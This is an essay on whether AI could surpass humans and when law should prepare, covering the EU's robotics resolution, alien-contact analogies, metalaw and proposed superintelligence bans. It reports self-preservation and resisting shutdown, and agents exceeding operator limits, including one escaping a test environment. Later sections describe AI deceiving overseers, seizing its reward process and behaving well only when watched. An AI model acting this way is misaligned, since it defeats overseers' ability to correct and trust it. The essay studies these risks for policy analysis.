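# Whether AI could surpass humans in mind and body, and when the law should prepare for it

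## The question and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing concerned with machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, translating letters and planning routes. Almost from the start, some of the field's founders expected such machines to overtake people. If they were right, legislatures have to decide whether to write rules for machines more capable than people before anyone has built one, or wait until they have seen what the machines do. If they act early, they may misjudge machines that nobody has yet observed, but if they wait, people may lose the power to enforce a law before it is passed.

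### What the claim can mean

The statement that "AI could outstrip humans" covers several predictions, and evidence for a modest one does little to support the bolder ones.

The most modest claim is that AI can surpass humans at a single task. Pocket calculators outdo everyone at arithmetic, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Neither required a new branch of law. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much larger claim: an AI system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Definitions of AGI differ, and some statutes and bills merge it with superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. The difference matters in drafting laws because a rule that applies from AGI onwards could take effect well before one that applies only to superintelligence.

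AGI and superintelligence both concern thought, which is separate from physical ability. Machines have long exceeded human strength and speed, with little alarm about the future of the species. A system with no body could surpass people intellectually, and a robot that understands very little could surpass them physically. The term "artificial entity" covers both, since it means a software system or robot that acts in the world with some independence from the people who made it.

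A conscious system is one that has experiences. An observer can test a system's capabilities by setting it tasks, but no score establishes that it is conscious. In people, ability and experience occur together, so it is natural to infer one from the other. To make that inference for a machine, we would need a theory of which processes give rise to experience, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some philosophers hold that the right kind of information processing would be enough. Even on their view, consciousness depends on how a system works inside, which could differ between two systems with equal scores. A lack of ability does not show a lack of experience either, since a newborn baby presumably feels pain but cannot add. A machine could therefore escape human control without feeling anything, and a machine with feelings might be harmless.

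### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made both the hopeful and the alarming version of the prediction within about a year. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine, answering in writing, could pass for a person. He left bodies out of the test, remarking that one should not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He granted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

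In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably soon surpass human powers, because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Writers on AI now call this outcome loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

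Turing said little about how machines would overtake people. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If someone built a machine that far surpassed every person in every intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

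The argument has a gap, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, the process slows down. But if Good was even roughly right, machines could go quickly from equaling their designers to far surpassing them, and a legislature that waited until machines equaled their designers might have little time left to prepare.

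### How a warning left the European Parliament's text

Half a century later the prediction reached the European Parliament. In January 2015 its Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so, and the group was preparing such a request. The rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, was Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg. Most of the draft dealt with practical matters such as driverless cars, care robots, data protection and who pays when a robot causes damage, but it also raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons".

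A resolution of this kind opens with recitals, lettered clauses that give the reasons for it. In recital I of the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, Delvaux (2016) warned that AI might overtake the human intellect within decades and that people might lose control of it if they were unprepared. The European Parliament adopted the final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. Recital P of that resolution retains part of the warning.

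| | Draft recital I, 31 May 2016 | Adopted recital P, 16 February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" | The same |
| When | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Condition | "if not prepared for" | None |
| What is at stake | Humanity's capacity "to control its own creation", and perhaps also its power to decide its own future and to survive as a species | Nothing stated |

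The prediction remained, but the reason for a legislature to care about it was dropped. The words about timing, "if not prepared for", were also dropped. They had made the danger depend on what people did beforehand.

The committee shortened the recital before the text reached the full Parliament. The version it sent, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), already has the short wording as recital Q. EU Reporter recorded that the committee approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament then struck out a different recital, about jobs lost to robots and a possible tax on robots' work, so Q became P. The final vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary page, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017).

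The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file of 26 October 2016 with the first 132 amendments to the draft, shows who wanted what. Five of them concern recital I:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete the whole recital.
- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the prediction, including "a few decades", and cut everything about control and survival.
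- Delvaux herself wanted to keep the whole warning but replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective".
- Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, would have kept the warning with "if not closely monitored" as its condition, and moved the danger to "some future point".
- Notis Marias, a Greek member of the same group, would have added only that AI might surpass people "to some degree".

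The adopted wording matches none of these. It has Delvaux's timing and Voss's ending, so it looks like a compromise between the two. Three of the five amendments would have kept the reference to human survival, and only one would have deleted the recital.

None of the seven members who signed these amendments attached a reason. The closest thing to an explanation is in the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, which the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017) records in the original languages under a Polish title. Kallas told members that if they thought about robots in terms of Star Wars and Terminator, "we get it wrong". Dita Charanzová, speaking for the internal market committee, wanted to keep to "the current realities of robotic systems" and objected to mixing science fiction with real problems such as liability. Both were discussing the report in general,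 so their remarks are only indirect evidence about recital I.

The committee seems to have cut speculation of every kind from the draft, both hopeful and fearful. It also removed the promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, a deletion that Delvaux and others had proposed. The draft had said that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics must apply to designers and operators until robots become "self-aware", if they ever do; the adopted text doesn't mention self-awareness. Nothing in the amendments or the debate shows that members examined the danger and found it small.

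Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, advised the committee on both points in a study it had requested, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016). She separated capability from consciousness more carefully than the draft did. She called it wrong to mention robot consciousness at all, and treated a robot's autonomy as a technical property that does not depend on consciousness. But she supported recital I's warning about keeping control, citing the warnings that Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had given in 2014 and 2015. The committee dropped that warning despite her support, along with the reference to self-awareness that she had objected to.

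Some concern about control remained. In paragraph 3 of the resolution, the European Parliament called it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines "at all times", a demand that was not in Delvaux's draft. In paragraph 7 it asked for research into "possible long-term risks", where the draft had asked for research with a way of checking results in the short term. The adopted text thus contains a strong principle of human control without the argument that had made control seem urgent. Its scope was also narrower than recital P might suggest. It lists at least a minor physical support among the features of a "smart robot", so a program running in a data centre would have fallen outside that definition even if it surpassed every human intellect.

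### What makes a rule early

Lawmakers adopt an anticipatory rule before the capability or harm it applies to has appeared, and a reactive rule after someone has demonstrated it. One statute can be both. For example, a law on damage by robots can cover the machines already in use as well as future ones that will learn and act in ways their makers did not foresee.

In what Nevejans called the classic, reactive approach, lawmakers legislate once a social or technological change calls for it. She thought the time to legislate on robots had come even though they were not yet common. Several members disagreed. Kallas proposed saying that industry could benefit from common European rules "once technologies emerge and mature", and Therese Comodini Cachia, Michał Boni and Tadeusz Zwiefka wanted to record the view of researchers and innovators that a liability framework might come too early and hinder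 innovation. Dario Tamburrano, an Italian member, took the opposite side in the plenary debate, arguing that legislators should make rules for the changes they can foresee before those changes arrive.

Beliefs about the danger do not determine whether someone wants to legislate now or wait. Dzhambazki was willing to keep the warning about human survival, but told the Parliament that legislation was premature. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, expected robots to surpass human intellect in the near future, and wanted ethical principles, compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund, but no legal personality for machines.

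Early rules can also take quite different forms, and the robotics file has an example of each. One form is a ban. In an opinion annexed to the Legal Affairs Committee's report, the Committee on Civil Liberties repeated the Parliament's demand for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. It adopted the opinion by 47 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. The Legal Affairs Committee, whose text concerned civil uses, did not take up the ban. Such a ban is difficult for lawmakers because they have to describe the thing in advance and be sure enough that they do not want it.

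A rule can instead take effect only once a condition is met. Delvaux had asked the Commission for legislation covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and for an update once it became possible to build robots more autonomous than anyone could then reasonably predict. Nevejans approved, arguing that a law can account only for foreseeable progress and needs a way to catch up with the rest. The committee kept the 10-to-15-year period but removed the update. A conditional rule is less demanding than a ban because it doesn't require predicting when the condition will be met, though someone must notice when it has been.

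A rule can also create an institution that can act later. The draft called for a European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts who would monitor the field and recommend measures. In the adopted resolution, the Parliament asked the Commission only to "consider" designating one. An agency can begin work before its founders know what it will find. Its usefulness depends on its powers, because an agency that can only make recommendations leaves the decision to a legislature that may be slow.

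Lawmakers and researchers have since developed four main answers. Some would ban superintelligence before anyone builds it, because they doubt that people could correct the mistake afterwards. Others would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) now, and tighten the rules as those models become more capable. Critics of such early rules would wait for evidence of a harm before regulating it. Others want the law to settle whether advanced artificial entities should have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties as people and companies do.

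## The argument that AI is a first encounter with non-human intelligence

Some of the people who want early rules describe AI as a kind of contact. On their view, humanity may meet another intelligence on Earth, in a machine it has built, before it finds one in space. They have mostly made the case in essays and talks, and left some of its steps unstated. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

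1. People have never dealt with an intelligence equal or superior to their own.
2. AI is becoming such an intelligence.
3. Its mind need not resemble a human mind.
4. Human habits and laws assume that the other party has a human mind and no more than human powers.

Conclusion: those habits and laws may fail when people deal with AI, so it is prudent to prepare beforehand.

A fine for breaking the law could fail against an AI in two ways. The AI might be clever enough to stop anyone from collecting the money, or it might have no use for money and so not fear losing it. The first failure comes from superior ability and the second from a strange mind, and an AI could have just one of these traits.

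Legal scholars have written mostly about AI's abilities. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's power to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might foresee and block any attempt to constrain it, or manipulate people into complying with it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law would make conflict between people and AGI worse. They assume that such systems will by default pursue goals people do not want.

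Getting from "may fail" to "prepare now" also requires assuming that a failure would do significant harm or be hard to reverse, and that people can learn enough about AI in advance to prepare usefully. People who make this argument seldom defend either assumption.

### Who makes the argument

Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist who leads a search for alien artefacts near Earth, asked in The Debrief's *Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence?* whether people would first recognise such intelligence in extraterrestrials or in AI. He thought there was a good chance of encountering one or the other within a decade. Copernicus showed that humanity is not at the physical centre of the universe, and Loeb expects the next such discovery to show that it is not at the intellectual centre either. He gave a more practical reason for concern in Scientific American's *How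 to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, where he argued that people have controlled their own fate so far because they are the smartest species on Earth. He also expects an artificial network with more connections than the brain has synapses to be as unpredictable as a human mind, but he doesn't show that the number of connections determines how unpredictable a network is.

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who founded several virtual reality and AI companies, emphasizes how different AI would be from humans. In an essay for VentureBeat, he wrote that engineers will build AI "to know humans, not to be human". Training on data about people would teach a system to predict them without making it think as they do. He considers such a mind more dangerous than one from a distant planet, because it would know from the start how people make decisions and what sways them. A friendly face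 and voice would also hide how different it was.

Rosenberg also expects an AGI to put its own survival first, because every intelligent species we know does so. This inference is weak because those species evolved by natural selection, which favours survival, whereas developers select AI systems for other things. An AI might still resist being switched off if staying on helped it to finish a task, but that argument doesn't depend on how other species behave.

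The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), first published in 2016, that the oldest civilisations may long ago have given way to machines, so an alien intelligence might itself be artificial. She doubts that such machines would be conscious, since a system that has mastered every task might run more efficiently without experience. She is also more careful than Rosenberg about when AI would become strange to humans. The first superintelligent systems might be loosely modelled on brains, and people might understand them in outline until the systems rewrote themselves into something unrecognisable. If she is right, people have the best chance of understanding these systems early on.

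The historian Yuval Noah Harari has compared AI to an alien invasion and, more recently, to immigration. Taylor's *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (2023) reports his speech at a London festival, where he said people would be terrified to hear that an alien species was coming in five years and would take away their power over the world, even if it also cured cancer. He thought they were already in that position, except that the threat was coming from California. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he warned at Davos in January 2026 of millions of "AI immigrants" that travel at the speed of light and may be loyal to a foreign company or government, and asked leaders whether their countries would recognise them as legal persons. He also told the story of Vortigern, the British king who invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight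 his enemies and lost the country to them. That comparison fits AI better than an alien landing does, because the mercenaries were invited.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses aliens to make a point about delay. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. His point would hold even if the aliens thought exactly as people do. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Russell called the arrival of superintelligent AI inherently unpredictable and put his own timeline at about eighty years, longer than that of most AI researchers.

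### Instructions for the day a signal arrives

People have made modest preparations for contact with extraterrestrials. The International Academy of Astronautics, a body of space specialists, has had principles for astronomers since 1989. Denning, Garrett and colleagues, who worked on revising them, describe the original as a voluntary framework. The latest version, dated 1 June 2026, is the academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). It replaces a 2010 version, and more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the update, according to a press release from the academy (2026).

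Under its eight principles, anyone who finds a possible signal should first try to confirm it, ideally with different instruments, at several facilities and through more than one organisation. They need not disclose this work until they have confirmed the signal, though they should correct rumours. They should then report promptly and fully to the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, publish the data with a peer-reviewed analysis, and store the data in at least two parts of the world. The Academy has a standing group of specialists in science, law, ethics and communication to advise after a discovery. Nobody should reply until there have been international consultations, through the UN and similar bodies, on whether to answer and what to say. The procedure for those consultations is left to a separate agreement.

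Michael Bohlander, a law professor and international judge, notes in *Metalaw* (2021) that no binding legal framework covers the search. He expects governments to take control as soon as they hear of a detection, but reports that a member of the European Space Agency told him anonymously that the agency would probably follow the principles.

Some of these instructions would suit AI with little change. An AI developer that believed it had built something near superintelligence could ask independent teams to check with different methods, then notify a named international body. Governments could appoint the advisory group before they needed it. But a voluntary duty to report would be weaker in AI than in astronomy, because astronomers usually want to publish a discovery, while a company may want to keep its most capable system secret from competitors.

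Other instructions would do harm if applied to AI. Keeping copies on two continents protects a radio recording as evidence, but doing this with an AI model would spread the system itself and make it harder to shut down. The rule against replying is no use for AI, because developers exchange messages with their systems throughout training and testing. There may also be no discovery to confirm. A signal either comes from extraterrestrials or it doesn't, whereas an AI system can surpass people in one skill after another without becoming superior on any particular day.

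The largest difference is that the Academy's principles apply after a discovery, when the other intelligence already exists, whereas with AI people can still decide whether to create that intelligence. A closer parallel in astronomy is deliberately sending messages to attract the attention of undetected civilisations, a subject expressly left out of the declaration. Schneider called sending such messages reckless as long as people cannot be confident of controlling a superintelligence.

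### Metalaw

The other preparation is a proposed body of law that Andrew Haley, an American space lawyer, called metalaw. In 1956 he told an astronautical congress in Rome that the golden rule might not work beyond Earth. Treating other beings as we wish to be treated assumes that they want what we want, and could injure or kill them. TIME quoted his proposed replacement in its report of the congress: "We must treat them as they desire to be treated."

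Ernst Fasan, an Austrian jurist, turned the idea into eleven rules, which he published in 1970. He relied on Immanuel Kant's test of whether everyone could follow a rule without contradiction. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, lists them in descending order of importance. In shortened form:

1. No one may demand the impossible.
2. No race has to follow a rule if doing so would amount to suicide.
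3. All intelligent races have, in principle, equal rights and values.
4. Each has the right of self-determination.
5. Each must avoid harming the others.
6. Each is entitled to its own living space.
7. Each may defend itself against harm.
8. Preserving one race comes before developing another.
9. Whoever causes damage must repair it.
10. The parties must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another race is an ethical duty and not a legal one.

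Bohlander thinks the scheme breaks down even between people and aliens. Adapting another lawyer's example, he imagines alien allies who enslave and eat the enemies they defeat. Haley's rule might require a human force to join in, because the aliens want it to, and also require the aliens to excuse the humans, because the humans want to be excused. The two requirements cancel out, and no court has authority over both sides to settle the matter. He adds that Fasan's rules on self-defence and on preserving one's own race could together justify exterminating the other race.

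Korbitz (2010), in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, observes that metalaw assumes beings who are living, sentient, free and mortal, and that an intelligent machine might be none of these. Fasan derived his rule about suicide from the instinct of self-preservation. It is unclear what would count as suicide for a program with a thousand copies, or why suicide would matter to a program without that instinct.

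Haley's rule also becomes circular when applied to something people build. Aliens would arrive with their own wants, whereas training shapes what an AI system seeks. A company could train a system to seek whatever suited the company and then treat it "as it desires". Equal rights and self-determination contradict the European Parliament's principle of constant human control. Kamil Muzyka's *The basic rules for coexistence* (2020) applies metalaw to AGI, but only to systems that nobody owns. A legislature would therefore have to settle the legal status of AGI systems before it could use metalaw.

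Haley's original warning against assuming that another mind wants what people want still holds. Bohlander's advice is also useful. He considers it premature to design a universal law around beings nobody has met, and would have lawyers work out how humans should act instead. Legislatures can take the same approach to AI by deciding today who must report a dangerous system and who may order it switched off, without any theory of what the system is like inside.

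### Animals, companies and libraries

People have always lived alongside animals, some of which have impressive minds, so AI would not be the first non-human intelligence they have encountered. Bohlander mentions that dolphins may be sapient, though people cannot discuss complex ideas with them. Early *Homo sapiens* also met Neanderthals, who may have been close to their equals, but left no laws about those encounters.

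Animals show that AI is not our first encounter with non-human intelligence, but the argument's premise still stands because it concerns intelligences equal or superior to people. Human law can treat animals mostly as property that owners must not abuse because people have power over them. A cow's mind is in many ways stranger to us than a chatbot's conversation, but it poses no threat to public order. The law has therefore never needed to prepare much for minds that are strange but not powerful. The treatment of animals also gives people little reassurance about how they would fare if AI became more capable than they are.

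Companies and states are harder to dismiss, because they can do things no individual could, such as design an airliner or run a national pension system. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that people have long lived among vast systems, such as markets and bureaucracies, that process information beyond any one person's grasp, and have regularly mistaken them for beings with intentions. They say the Singularity, the rupture that some people expect from AI, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

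Chesterman replies that companies are made of people, and that one can ultimately trace a company's decisions to them. Prosecutors can therefore charge a director, and an employee can refuse an order or report it. Companies also act slowly, because people have to meet to make decisions. An AI system could surpass an individual without containing any people who could be charged, refuse an order or report it.

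The reply holds only as long as people do the companies' work. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI plan, as arguing that orders get distorted as they pass down through layers of staff. Ball expects managers to be able to command up to millions of AI agents in unison soon. Farrell and Shalizi doubt this, because organisations depend on people at every level adjusting to one another. But to the extent that Ball is right, companies would lose the employees who can now refuse orders.

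The objection is therefore partly right. People have already lived with things more capable than any one person, and lawmakers who treat AI as wholly unprecedented would ignore that experience. But the experience isn't all reassuring, because two of the institutions that now restrain finance, American deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, were created only after the crash of 1929.

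A third group of critics denies that today's AI is a mind. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models let people use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries do. The models also reorganise that information, as markets do when they compress many facts about supply and demand into a price. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

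If so, it is wrong to call these systems alien intelligences, both because they have no minds and because their contents are human. Farrell and colleagues add that making the models larger will not turn them into agents. They cite the models' tendency to produce falsehoods as evidence that the models have no conception of truth. They grant that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an intelligent agent, because human brains do, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from having them.

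The argument about falsehoods is the weakest. Loeb answers that many of his summer interns hallucinate too, and a system can make silly mistakes at some tasks while surpassing people at others. The comparison with a library is also weaker now that AI systems solve problems whose answers nobody had written down. Human training data does not guarantee human motives. Whatever one thinks of Rosenberg's forecasts, his distinction between knowing people and being like them is sound, because a system can learn to predict what a frightened person would write without being afraid.

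Because AI is trained on human data, it is less foreign than a visitor from another star would be. Its developers can read its output, and it has learned human concepts along with human languages. The claim that its mind "need not" resemble ours still holds, but Rosenberg's claim that it will be nothing like ours goes well beyond the evidence.

These critics think AI can do harm. Farrell and colleagues argue that AI is potentially more important when seen as a cultural technology, and they want people to examine who owns the models and who loses because of them. They worry that stories about superintelligence distract from these questions. As an example, Farrell and Shalizi report that shortly after Donald Trump's second election, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The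 person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how someone who believes a non-human intelligence is coming can use that belief to justify dismantling the institutions that would have to manage its arrival.

They are less persuasive when they trace current debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, because Turing and Good had made the central predictions decades earlier. In any case, a prediction's origin doesn't determine whether it is true.

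### What early rules need from the comparison

Most of the case for early rules does not depend on AI being alien. Good's intelligence explosion would work the same way if the machines had human personalities. Chesterman's point about enforcement also depends on power rather than on how alien the machines are. Russell's complaint would apply to any development with a long lead time that the public ignored.

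Harari and Rosenberg propose rules that a legislature could apply to products already on sale, even if it agreed with Farrell and colleagues that there is no mind behind them. Harari wants to deny bots freedom of speech, forbid AI to pose as human, and tax large AI investments to pay for regulation. Rosenberg wants to limit systems that monitor and manipulate the public, and to keep people involved in automated decisions.

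The comparison helps show how to judge an AI system's intentions. People judge each other's intentions largely by what they say, which works fairly well because they share a psychology. If an AI's mind may differ from a human's, a warm and fluent answer is poor evidence of what the system will do next. Regulators would then have reason to rely on tests of how it behaves, including when it has no sign that anyone is watching, and to avoid penalties that work only on someone who fears prison or poverty.

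The comparison with an alien arrival is misleading because nobody on Earth could stop an alien fleet from setting out, whereas a superintelligence will exist only if someone builds it. That is why some people want the law to forbid building it. Some who make the comparison say that AI can't be stopped either. Rosenberg writes that alien minds are coming whether or not people prepare, and that no innovation has ever been contained. Harari said that people cannot simply stop the technology's development, though he added that they need not deploy everything they develop. They may be right that competition makes restraint impossible, but that claim needs evidence about how companies and governments behave. Chesterman lists human cloning and biological and chemical weapons among the things for which states have drawn red lines.

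## The case for forbidding superintelligence before it exists

Most safety law assumes that regulators can correct mistakes. They can withdraw a drug that damages patients' livers or ground a fleet of aircraft with a faulty part, though some people may be hurt first. Those who would forbid superintelligence argue that regulators could lose this power. If a superintelligence could block any attempt to constrain it, as Chesterman warned, people might never regain control. A law meant to prevent this has to be in force before anyone can build such a system.

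The argument for a ban is that a superintelligence might turn against people and nobody knows how to rule this out, which is enough reason to forbid it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who introduced a ban in the UK Parliament in September 2026, told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep such a system under control, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The argument therefore supports a ban only until researchers learn how to do this, which may never happen.

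A licensing law would be milder than a ban and could also be in force before superintelligence exists. It would require a developer to show that a system was safe before building or releasing it. A ban would be better than licensing only if the licensing authority couldn't tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one.

### Why safety tests might not be enough

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024), a *Science* article whose five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives a reason to think it couldn't. The article focuses on long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose their actions by how well they expect those actions to serve a goal over a long period. Many such agents learn by reinforcement, which means the developer rewards good results and the agent learns to do whatever brings more reward.

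Suppose a company rewards an agent according to its managers' ratings. A weak agent gets good ratings by doing good work, but a very capable one that plans years ahead might work out that it could get more reward by taking over the rating process, and that the managers would stop it if they noticed. It would then have a reason to deceive them until it could keep them from interfering. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planners generally have this incentive, however they were made, because being switched off would keep them from achieving their goals.

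Developers can't rely on testing a superintelligent agent before they release it. To learn what it would do with a chance to escape control, testers have to give it that chance or make it believe it has one. If the chance is real, the test may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. If the chance is fake and the agent can tell, it may behave well only because people are watching, and testers won't learn what it would do with a real one. The only other option is a fake chance that the agent believes is real, but testers can't count on fooling something cleverer than they are.

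Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also wanted mandatory reporting by developers. Controls on resources are attractive because a regulator can count computer chips more easily than it can measure an agent's ability to deceive.

The argument only covers tests of behaviour. If researchers could read an agent's goals from its internal workings, or prove mathematically that it would accept correction, they could judge it safe without giving it a chance to escape. Neither method is reliable enough yet. The word "sufficiently" also matters, because testers can still fool an agent that is less clever than they are. The article targets long-term planners, a category that only partly overlaps with superintelligence. A system that only answered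 questions might surpass people without making long-term plans, and a long-term planner might be dangerous even if people were still better at some things.

Evidence since 2024 is mixed. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the UK's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), described several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In one case, an agent broke out of an isolated test environment. All the incidents arose in testing or development, so testing capable agents already carries some danger. But the tests also revealed the kind of behaviour that Cohen and colleagues expected tests to miss. Narayan added that known security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

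In some cases, he said, developers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models still believed it after reaching the real internet. Cohen and colleagues feared an agent that would behave well in tests and wait for a real opportunity to misbehave. These models did nearly the opposite, misbehaving in what they took to be a test. Other research is closer to that fear. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and misbehaved less when they did. Testers are still learning a great deal from today's models, so the dilemma does not yet hold in full, but there are early signs of both its halves.

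### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. They include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, and people as far apart in politics as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

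If Cohen and colleagues are right, testing could not supply the evidence for scientific consensus, so scientists would have to get it from theory or from inspecting how a system works inside. Consensus could then take a very long time, and some supporters would be content with that. The demand for public support concerns consent more than safety. Voters might refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe, because they didn't want to lose their work or their say in public affairs to it. The signatories did not name anyone to judge when either condition had been met.

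Polls suggest that public support for developing superintelligence is some way off. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before publishing the statement and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. In a January 2025 YouGov survey for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI.

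Both sponsors campaign for a ban, and the wording of their polls probably helped them. The American figure combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superintelligence, and few respondents are likely to object to requiring proof. More might have objected if the question had mentioned a possible cure for cancer or the chance that China would build it first. The polls are good evidence that the public is uneasy about superintelligence, but weaker evidence that it would back a particular bill.

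### The American and British bills

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sobel introduced his bill in the Commons five days later. ControlAI had written the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

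| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence |
| Other limits | A pause on advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules and reviews in place | Monitoring of precursors, with power to restrict them |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Large fines or imprisonment |
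| Other countries | A policy of seeking agreements, working with allies and using export controls | A duty on the government to seek a global ban |

The American ban would be permanent, which is more than the Statement on Superintelligence calls for and more than the argument from ignorance can justify. Congress could repeal it, but its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, set no condition for repeal in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary also defines superintelligence to include systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could apply to AGI.

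A new cabinet-level department, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban. It would monitor frontier AI at every stage of its life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Once the pause ended, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems that fall below the banned level, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

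The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the case for the ban, because a system that nobody could correct would also be impossible to destroy. The power makes more sense for a system that the department found before anyone had deployed it.

A ban on only the finished system could come too late, because a developer might not know that a model was superintelligent until after training it, when the danger would already exist. Both bills therefore cover earlier stages of development. The American bill would pause advanced development generally. The British bill would restrict precursor capabilities, which are abilities that could lead to superintelligence, such as automating AI research. The stated purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is accordingly the "effective prevention" of superintelligence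 in the UK.

Sanders and Casar say they are holding the companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" and Meta's to "stop development" if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. A statute would help even if a company meant what it said, because it would also bind the competitors that the company feared losing ground to.

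Neither bill has become law, and neither looks likely to soon. Cappelletti gave the American bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and the president has resisted calls for more oversight. In Britain, very few bills from individual members pass without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask for that support. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

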